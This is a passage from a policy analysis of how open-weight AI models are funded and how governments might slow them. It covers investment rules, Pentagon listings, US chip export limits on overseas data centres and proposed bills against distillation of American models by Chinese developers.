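The objection to how they did it is harder to answer. Civitai changed its rules in April without knowing whether that would be enough, lost its processor anyway, and then deleted harmless pictures along with abusive ones. Its users had nowhere to appeal. The complaints against counterfeiters followed a much better procedure, in which a brand owner had to buy the product, show that a particular seller was infringing its trademark, and submit the evidence to the card network. Even sanctions offer more protection in one respect, because a listed party can petition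 the Treasury and go to court. Tornado Cash's users also got a ruling, though it took 27 months.

Card networks could fix part of this by publishing specific rules for AI services, giving reasons and notice before a cut-off, and allowing an appeal. A rule for models that make sexual images of real people without their consent would be fairly easy to write. A rule for K3 would be much harder, because Americans can lawfully use it and most who do use it for ordinary work. A processor that dropped Moonshot today would be guessing at what the government wanted, and officials who had threatened it into doing so might well be breaking the law.

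## Who pays for open-weight models, and what happens when they stop?

Card companies and banks handle a developer's sales, but the developer needs a great deal of money to train a model before it has anything to sell. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the full cost of a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Andy Konwinski runs the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds open research, so he has a cause to promote, but few people in the industry would dispute the figure. Companies and governments that pay this much for a model anyone can copy expect to gain in some other way.

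### Nvidia and the $26 billion

Nvidia gains when people run AI models, because most models run on its chips. A free model that thousands of companies can adapt creates more demand for chips than a closed one that a single laboratory serves. But in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia warns investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy them on competitors' hardware. That gives Nvidia a reason to pay for open models that work best on its own chips.

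In March 2026, news reports citing Nvidia's filings put its planned spending on open-weight models at $26 billion over five years. A note in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025 also gives a figure of $26 billion, but for commitments to rent computing from cloud companies, with payments continuing past 2031. Nvidia expected to use the computing for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own rental service, and the note doesn't mention open models.

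The filing alone doesn't support the headline, though Nvidia may have told reporters more than it put in the accounts. Nvidia's research also covers chips, robots and self-driving cars. By April 2026 the commitments had grown to $30 billion, mainly for research, and Nvidia said some of the capacity could shrink or end early. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* gives $29 billion for the following quarter. Nvidia's research computing could exceed these figures, because the company also expects to lease data centres of its own.

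Nvidia's investments are just as hard to interpret, because some of the money goes to closed developers. The company put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to January 2026, and another $18.6 billion in the next three months. In November 2025, for example, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a closed developer. The $6 billion Poolside deal and the planned purchase of Hugging Face are better evidence of what Nvidia will pay for open models.

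### Cloud companies and start-ups

A cloud company can sell the computing needed to run a free model without having trained the model itself. Alibaba trains models and sells computing. Its Qwen models attract customers to its cloud business, and in February 2025 the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Moonshot has no large cloud of its own. It has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its K3 model and sharing the revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*.

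Moonshot gives its weights away partly to win customers for its paid service. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, rose from $300 million in June 2026 to $1 billion by early October. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* that people familiar with the company expected $2 billion by December. This rapid growth suggests that releasing the weights of its K3 model didn't ruin Moonshot's sales, though it doesn't show that the company makes a profit. In July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that investors were paying high prices even while open-weight AI lost money.

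DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that the company raised its first outside funding in June, with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, putting in a controlling share himself. The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A much larger round followed in October.

| Developer | Known fundraising | Value in autumn 2026 | Backers include |
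|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | More than $5.5 billion by May 2026, then further rounds | About $50 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile |
| DeepSeek | About 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) in two rounds | About $74 billion | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, CATL |
| Z.ai | About $560 million from its January 2026 share listing, besides earlier private rounds | $66 billion | Public shareholders, Chinese local governments |

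Z.ai's listing proceeds come from a public share sale. The other two companies are private, so their figures are less certain. Moonshot's total comes from a fundraising document that Reuters saw. DeepSeek's comes from Chinese media reports, which The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* summarised when the second round was nearing completion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives a similar size for that round and adds that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

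### Governments and charities

Governments fund open models mainly to gain influence and independence. The United Arab Emirates has done so for years through its universities. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 conversation in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert suggests that such countries publish their weights because a closed model that is worse than ChatGPT gives its owner little power, while a free one may at least attract users.

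Most public programmes have much smaller budgets than the companies. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres that is building open models, has a budget of €37.4 million. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Nvidia added $77 million, partly in equipment. The total, $152 million over five years, would pay for only a fraction of one frontier model at Konwinski's price.

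*If open source is to win, it must go public*, by Tan, Vincent and colleagues, argues that publishing models isn't enough, because using them also takes computing power, further training and oversight that few organisations can provide. It calls on governments to build public infrastructure to provide these. If they did, some open models would depend on annual government budgets rather than on whether a company found it profitable to release them.

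### Meta stopped publishing but kept spending

Meta was for several years the largest American funder of open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was necessary for a good future with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that a year later he wrote about the risks of superintelligence and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta's Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, had disappointed many users.

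Meta didn't cut its AI budget. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. In April 2026 the new team released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg said open models would follow.

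People who already had Llama kept it. Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site in the summer of 2026, next to the Muse models. Rai reported 227 million downloads of Meta's models for 2026, most of them presumably of older models. But developers could no longer expect a better Llama, which worried the many who had built products on it. They could keep an ageing model, pay for a closed one or move to another open family such as Qwen.

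Meta's break lasted about sixteen months, until 10 August 2026, when it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). On 15 October it released an open-weight Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The model is less than a third of K3's size, but Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had already described the planned releases as the largest American open models.

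Zuckerberg said he returned to open weights because a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI. Meta also had a commercial reason, since open weights set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's shareholder votes, so outside shareholders couldn't have forced him to publish in April or stopped him in August. But he has promised Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them.

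This was a change of release policy rather than a loss of funding. It stopped new open models for a while just as effectively as a funding cut would have, but it was much easier to reverse because Meta still had the researchers, the chips and a finished model.

### The Allen Institute lost people as well as certainty

Ai2 is a better example of what happens when a developer comes under financial pressure. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and his money has paid for most of its work. Lambert, who worked there, put its budget at around $100 million a year, which was enough to train decent models but not to keep up with the frontier. He told Ball in March 2026 that what he was working on was "totally falling behind".

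That month the institute's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down. He and several senior researchers went to Microsoft. Press reports at the time linked the departures to the cost of competing with companies and to a shift by the foundation that manages Allen's money towards funding particular projects and practical uses of AI. An institute that has to win approval for each project will find it harder to plan a series of ever larger models.

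The released copies were not affected. Because Ai2 also publishes its data and code, another group could in principle continue the work on its Olmo models, which nobody outside Meta could do with Llama. Ai2 has continued to operate and publish. The federal and Nvidia funding averages about $30 million a year, nearly a third of the budget Lambert described, though Ai2 shares the project with several universities.

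Researchers are the users most at risk. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert's April 2026 essay in Interconnects, mentions that people who study the inner workings of models are among Olmo's heaviest users. They often need to know what data a model was trained on, which rules out Qwen and K3. Some of their experiments would have no good substitute for Olmo, though a business could replace it in an afternoon.

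Sometimes the people who leave find a new funder. Stability AI, which popularised the Stable Diffusion image models, ran short of money in 2023 and early 2024, and its chief executive resigned in March 2024. Several of the scientists behind the models had already left. By August they had started Black Forest Labs with $31 million from investors and published the weights of a new image model, FLUX.1. That much money can pay for a good image model, but it would cover little of what a team of former Ai2 researchers would need to build a competitor to K3.

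### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert argues that as costs rise, fewer companies will be willing to publish their best models. A company can give a model away for publicity when training costs millions of dollars, but when it costs billions, the company needs the revenue to build the next model. Investors will eventually object, and Lambert expects Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to feel the pressure first.

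A developer can still publish a small model to attract customers while selling a much better closed one, as Google does with Gemma. Interconnects therefore predicts that more companies will publish small models and fewer will publish models near the frontier.

Companies that depend on strong open models would then have to secure a supply. Lambert suggests that they share the cost, with each company paying a tenth or even a fiftieth. For a $2 billion model, that would be $200 million or $40 million each. In return they might get early access and some say over model sizes. He sees the coalition Nvidia formed in March 2026 as an attempt to start such an arrangement with one rich company's money.

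He doesn't expect Nvidia to pay indefinitely. Its open models might compete too well with its biggest customers' models, or its customers might design their own chips and reduce its profits. Nvidia might also keep its best model for itself. These are guesses about the 2030s, but Meta's sixteen-month break shows how quickly a single funder can change its plans.

Members of a consortium have to agree on what to build, which is difficult. Lambert admits that he would usually expect such a project to fail, because training a good model requires one team with a clear aim, not a committee trying to serve everybody. According to another post on Interconnects, companies have preferred to build their own models because the best results come from fitting a model closely to one company's hardware and data, which a shared model can't do for every member. A reader of the consortium essay added that members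 would have to settle who owns the results, and would keep their most valuable discoveries to themselves.

In the March conversation, Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could contribute too. These funds together hold trillions of dollars, so money wouldn't be the main obstacle. But he thought a global consortium would probably be a bad outcome, and Lambert agreed that it would produce worse AI.

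Events since April have gone against Lambert's forecast about Chinese start-ups. Moonshot reached a $50 billion valuation, and DeepSeek raised more in a few months than most AI companies raise in their lifetime. But Lambert was writing about the coming years, and investors may be paying these prices because they expect the companies to charge for their best models later. Once Moonshot goes public, its shareholders can compare its revenue with that of closed competitors every few months. Alibaba has already kept its latest flagship model closed. Lambert's forecast still seems likely to come true, at least for companies without a rich parent company or a government behind them.

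### American limits on investment in China

Washington can stop Americans from investing in Moonshot, though it can't order Chinese investors to pull out. A Treasury programme that took effect on 2 January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. It covers purchases of shares, some loans and joint ventures.

For AI, the rules depend on a model's purpose and the computing power used to train it. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model for military or mass-surveillance use, or any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors have to tell the Treasury about deals involving models below these limits if training took more than 10^23 operations. The Treasury can fine people who break the rules and force them to sell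 their stake.

K3 is probably over the limit for a ban. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach 10^25 operations after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens,

or 16 trillion. Alibaba used more than twice that for Qwen3 in 2025. An American venture capital fund therefore probably can't buy new shares directly from Moonshot.

Publicly traded shares are exempt, including those on foreign exchanges. Americans can buy Z.ai's shares in Hong Kong, and could buy Moonshot's once they start trading there, unless another rule forbids it. The exemption makes sense for ordinary investors, who bring a company no expertise or contacts. But a healthy market for its shares helps a company raise more money and pay its staff in stock. Moonshot plans to list in the first quarter of 2027 and has considered raising up to $5 billion.

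Congress put the investment limits into law in December 2025, as part of the annual defence act, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new rules. Moonshot hopes to list at roughly the same time. If the new rules kept the exception, the law would mostly restrict the private funding rounds that Moonshot has now finished.

American money was already leaving China before the Treasury programme existed. Sequoia Capital, the California venture firm, announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business, which became HSG. Congress had already been asking questions about American investors in China. HSG later backed Moonshot. Beijing has also pushed Moonshot towards domestic ownership. Before filing for its listing, Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding structure with a Chinese one to get regulators' approval, according to The Straits Times.

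Investment limits came too late to have much effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can raise billions at home, but they may still matter for younger companies that need an experienced foreign backer.

### The Pentagon's list

Since 2021 a US law has required the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The list's main legal effect is to restrict Pentagon purchases. Since 30 June 2026 the department hasn't been able to sign new contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it can't buy their products through other suppliers either. Being listed doesn't freeze a company's money or forbid Americans to own its shares, though people often take it for a form of sanctions.

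The Pentagon's list mostly harms a company's reputation. Tencent's shares fell about 7% in a day when the Pentagon added it in January 2025, but the listing did little to stop it from funding AI. A year and a half later, Tencent and CATL, which was added at the same time, became the largest outside backers in DeepSeek's first funding round.

In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version of the list that included Alibaba and withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denies being a military company and has sued to challenge its designation. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge that the evidence against it was too weak, and the Pentagon then agreed to drop its designation. In 2025 the sensor company Hesai and the drone maker DJI both lost their cases, under a newer law with a broader definition of a military company. Xiaomi's case probably helps Alibaba less than it might seem, because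 it involved a different law and a different consequence, a ban on American investment.

The case matters less for Qwen than its publicity suggests, because Alibaba pays for Qwen out of its own income, most of which comes from China. If Alibaba lost, some American customers would leave and its shares might become less attractive, but the training budget would stay largely intact. A win wouldn't protect Qwen from a purchasing ban aimed at Chinese models in general.

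### Conditions on public grants

A government has more control over developers it pays. It can refuse to renew a grant, require safety tests before publication or forbid the recipient to release weights above some level of capability. The CHIPS Act of 2022 is a precedent for using subsidies this way. Chip makers that accept its money generally can't expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can demand the money back if they do.

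At present, American grants mostly encourage publication. The National Science Foundation supports the Ai2 project because the results will be open. If the foundation changed this policy, Ai2 could publish less or try to replace the grant, which provides up to $15 million a year on average. Replacing it would be difficult but possible. Meta and Moonshot don't depend on American research grants, so a grant condition wouldn't affect them.

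The Constitution also limits the government's control over grant recipients. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government can decide what a grant pays for, but can't use the grant to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. If courts treated weights as speech, an agency could probably forbid Ai2 to publish a model the agency had paid for, but not one that Ai2 had trained separately with private money.

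### Few funders at the frontier, many below it

Small open models are very hard to defund because so many organizations can afford to train one. Meta reported using about 1.3 million hours on H100 chips to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charges for spare capacity, that comes to about $2.6 million. The full cost would be several times higher, because this figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but hundreds of companies, universities and governments could still pay it. A person who only wants to modify an existing model may need less than a thousand dollars.

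Far fewer funders back labs near the frontier, and some back several of them. Tencent has backed both Moonshot and DeepSeek and develops its own models. Alibaba backs Moonshot and pays for Qwen. Both also invested in Z.ai and MiniMax before those companies went public. If Alibaba and Tencent decided that the best models should stay closed, they could argue for that at almost every leading Chinese lab, though without a controlling vote. DeepSeek would be the hardest to persuade because Liang has kept control of it.

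China's government could pressure Alibaba, Tencent and the state-backed funds much more easily than Washington could. Washington's strongest option would be to impose blocking sanctions on Alibaba or Tencent themselves. These would also affect American shareholders and the many businesses that trade through Alibaba or use Tencent's payment services, and Beijing would almost certainly retaliate.

If private investors withdrew, Chinese public money could replace at least some of their funding. Z.ai has already attracted such money under milder pressure. In March 2025, two months after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, investors backed by the governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million). They may have planned their investments before the listing, but it didn't stop them from going ahead. China also set up a national AI investment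 fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025.

Public money might not keep the weights open, though. A ministry that pays for a model may want to reserve it for domestic companies or the armed forces, and Chinese regulators have already opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, Bloomberg reported, citing The Information. Cutting off private funding could therefore reduce the number of open releases without reducing China's AI capability much. That would help somewhat against criminals who rely on downloads, but it would do little if the American government's worry is what China's government can build. Computing power may be harder for Beijing to replace than money.

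## Can limits on chips and distillation slow the next release?

Training a new model takes far more computing power than running a finished one. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest Chinese training runs so far have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose an Nvidia H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its advertised maximum. A single chip would then need

2 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 580,000 days,

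so a developer that wanted to finish in three months would need about 6,400 of them, plus more for experiments beforehand. The chips also need very fast connections to each other, because they constantly exchange intermediate results. The finished K3 runs on one machine with eight B300s.

Training is therefore the stage most open to outside pressure. A developer can't easily hide its need for thousands of advanced chips, and few suppliers can meet it. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. Uren (2026) reports in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* that two journalists toured Chinese AI labs in May 2026 and heard from practically every researcher that their companies were short of computing power. Uren thinks that access to hardware will decide the contest between the two countries, and that tighter chip controls would help the United States more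 than blacklisting Chinese labs.

Chinese developers have partly got round the restrictions by renting chips abroad. Engineers in Beijing can train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, without the chips ever entering China.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November and closes much of this gap. The bureau runs the department's export controls. The duty to apply under the rule falls on companies that ship advanced AI chips or hold them abroad, not on Moonshot.

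A supplier now needs a licence to send these chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so Moonshot couldn't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia.

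"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take more than two years to complete one of the largest Chinese training runs. Judging by Nvidia's published speeds, the limit is equivalent to about 200 of the newer B300s, three times as many as Moonshot recommends for serving K3 to many customers. The rule covers both training and inference, but a limit this high mainly restricts training.

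If a German company buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to Moonshot, the seller needs a licence. If the company plans to rent Moonshot only 500, the seller doesn't need one, but if the number later rises to 1,000, the company must get a licence itself, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of smuggling, the seller generally needs a licence whoever the customers are, unless the buyer is an American company.

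Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if a network lets them work as a single unit. Moonshot could still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centres for separate experiments, but if it linked them for one training run, their combined capacity would count towards the limit. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the centre won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese use.

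*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, says it is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, a large data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies. The firm also reads the rule as covering only data centres outside the United States. On that reading, an American cloud company could in principle rent computing power in its US data centres to Moonshot without a licence under this rule, though the prospect of scrutiny from Congress would probably deter most.

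### What existing data centres have to do

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue. In guidance on 1 December, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case, VOA reported. AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must have the licence by then, not merely have applied for it. An operator without one could lose its supply of American chips, which a company needs if it plans to expand.

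The bureau also says some of this business was illegal before November, because an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or remotely used more than half of a centre's computing. The bureau advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that non-Chinese companies must make up 51% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

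The legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that selling computing power wasn't subject to export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it shared some legislators' doubts about its existing powers. The new rule attaches the condition to the chips, which suppliers do export. This puts the government in a stronger position than when it treated the use of Claude Fable 5 as an export, but a data-centre operator could still challenge the part that covers chips it already owns.

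The same document formally deletes the 2025 export-control entry for closed model weights, so the bureau now controls the chips used to train a model much more tightly than the model itself.

### The listings of Apex and Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put eight companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. They include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and Megaspeed, the data-centre company at the heart of the scandal in which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as head of Nvidia. Alibaba called the decision on Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

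The new listings could make it harder for Alibaba, which trains Qwen, to expand its computing abroad, even though they don't name it. The November rule applies to any supplier and allows some Chinese use, while a listing cuts off a named company at any scale. Listings are easier to evade because a listed company's owners can set up a new company. Data centres that have to know their customers' parent companies under the November rule should be able to spot this more easily.

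### Early signs of delay

The best evidence so far is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

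Z.ai can't have missed its November date mainly because of a rule that took effect on the 19th. The same source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation. Moonshot's twelve months is a worst-case forecast, and case-by-case licensing may let it keep some of its overseas computing. All the sources are anonymous, and people close to a Chinese developer may have reason to exaggerate the damage to excuse a late product or encourage opposition to the rule.

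Still, the forecast is plausible. If each release needs the same amount of computing, a developer that loses half its supply will take twice as long. Moonshot's estimate would therefore fit if about half its computing for new models were abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3, but K3.1 Pro is the same size and may have reused much of K3's training.

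Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reported. The price of renting a B300 chip was $7.72 an hour at the end of October and then fell 7%. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though chip rental prices also fall for other reasons.

### What distillation adds

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, mostly helps with post-training, the later part of training. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples and exercises to improve the model at particular tasks, such as writing software. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation will affect some Chinese labs sooner, because they interfere with post-training for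 intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing matter more for the large pretraining runs behind a flagship model.

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies largely from internet addresses and other account data that outsiders can't check. In September it said it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning (the working a model does before it answers) and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

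These numbers are small next to pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion, or 0.02% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. But 3.4 million good answers is a lot for post-training. In January 2025 DeepSeek made several small open models much better at mathematics by training them on 800,000 examples, produced mainly with its own R1. So distillation could have substantially improved a Chinese model, but the developer would still have needed the chips to pretrain it.

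The same distinction applies to the accusation about K3. The White House said that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, but Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to collect answers for post-training but far too little to pretrain a model of K3's size on them. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), also cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against copying. The interval shows that Moonshot can't have built K3 from Fable alone, but it doesn't rule out some use of Fable near the end of training, or of earlier Claude models before that.

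American companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that send similar questions. Each company sees only its own traffic, and competition law discourages them from sharing what they find. Uren describes a proposed law, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, that would let them do so. He thinks it would help disrupt some distillation campaigns sooner.

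Open weights limit what these measures can achieve. Once Moonshot has published K3's weights, other developers can generate as many answers from it as their computing power allows, and no provider can detect or block them. Blocking access to Claude would therefore mostly slow the leading Chinese labs, which need to train on answers from a model better than the best open one. Labs further behind can train on K3's answers instead.

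### Two bills against distillation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced in April, would require the State Department to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". The bill defines these as taking a closed American model's capabilities without permission to train another model, whether by bypassing access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid it. The department would have 180 days for its assessment, which would also cover companies that sell fraudulent accounts. The department could infer a customer's purpose from the volume and pattern of questions, the coordinated use of several accounts, or the timing of a new model's development.

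The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has sponsors from both parties. It uses a nearly identical definition but puts the Commerce Department in charge. Commerce would publish a list of attackers and would have to add them and their majority-owned subsidiaries to the Entity List within 210 days of the bill becoming law. The president would also have to impose blocking sanctions on them, which would go well beyond July's threats. He could waive the penalties only after certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

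Despite its title, the BLADE Act sets no minimum amount of distillation, so a foreign company that broke a provider's terms on a small scale could in principle face the same sanctions as one that ran thousands of false accounts. The definition covers any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, which could include a French start-up as well as a Chinese one. A minimum volume, or a requirement of fraud, would make the penalties more proportionate. The evidence would also need independent review, because much of it would come from American companies that compete with the accused.

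Neither bill would directly ban weights made partly by distillation. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, its existing models would remain in use, though blocking sanctions would create legal uncertainty for hosts. Both bills, like Senator Hawley's, will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first.

### Chips from Huawei and elsewhere

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important substitute for Nvidia's. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use them, according to VOA. That should give both companies an advantage over Moonshot if overseas computing becomes unavailable. But Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. Ascend systems can already run K3.1 Pro, but training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a single fault can interrupt them all.

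DeepSeek seems to have run into this problem in 2025. In August of that year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had persistent technical trouble, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. Huawei has since had more than a year to improve its systems. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether they can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Alibaba is also counting on chips it designs itself to make up for what it loses abroad.

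Chinese developers can also still get some Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering sales of the H200 to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau's *News and Updates* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that the sale won't reduce the supply for American customers. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100. The United States could therefore approve the sale of 1,000 H200s to a company in Beijing but refuse to let the same company rent 1,000 in Malaysia. This may be defensible, since officials can attach conditions to either licence, but every approval in China weakens the November rule. Smuggling weakens it too. Tom's Hardware reported that B300s had turned up in a data centre used by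 China Telecom.

Moonshot could lawfully rent European data centres for post-training or small models, but it would struggle to pretrain a successor to K3 there without American approval. The limit of 12 million TPP applies worldwide, so a data centre in Finland needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers, just as one in Malaysia does. Unlike in Malaysia, however, a supplier can send chips to most of Europe without a licence if it does not know they will serve such customers, so enforcement depends on the operator being honest about who its customers are.

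More efficient designs, such as the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.4, may help more. If Moonshot lost half its computing but learned to train its models with half as much, it could keep releasing a major model every six months. Its American competitors could use the same method, especially if Moonshot published it, so Moonshot might stay on schedule and still fall further behind. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term. He also expects the move to domestic hardware to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, so American restrictions may be effective for only a few years.

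### What a delay can and can't achieve

Losing overseas computing could set Moonshot back by six months or more, but the best open model would probably be delayed by less, because Z.ai, DeepSeek or Meta might publish something comparable first. Even a short delay would give defenders more time to fix software. It would also serve Amodei's aim of keeping an authoritarian government from leading in AI, whether or not the delayed model would have been open.

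Chip controls slow a closed Qwen flagship just as much as an open Kimi, and give neither developer a reason to keep its weights private. This is a weakness if the goal is to limit open weights. In theory, the bureau could license Moonshot to keep its overseas computing only if it kept the resulting model's weights private and offered the model through an API. The November rule does not require this, and the White House has said that it supports open weights in general.

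The controls don't restrict released copies. The limit covers computing provided to or for Chinese companies, so a European inference provider can serve K3 to European customers on any number of chips, at least if it isn't acting on Moonshot's behalf.

Scarce computing may even encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of announcing K3 because it didn't have enough chips to serve them. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips run the model, which spread Moonshot's name and may bring in some revenue through hosting deals. A developer with plenty of computing could have kept those customers for itself. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

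The evidence that scarce computing leads developers to publish weights is only circumstantial. Moonshot published weights before K3, and Meta and Nvidia publish models despite having abundant computing. Developers also publish to win users' trust and attract staff. But if scarcity is an important reason, the November rule could reduce the number of large Chinese models while making their developers more likely to release the weights of each one. Moonshot's next major release will be an early test. If the company has lost computing abroad by then, it may wait less than the eleven days it took to publish K3's weights.

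## How do the main policy proposals compare?

Moonshot's practice of selling access to a model before publishing the weights also gives governments a chance to test it. During K3's eleven days as a paid service, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tested how well the model could hack. They published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. Neither body had the power to stop the release, but several proposals would make passing such a test a condition of releasing or selling a model.

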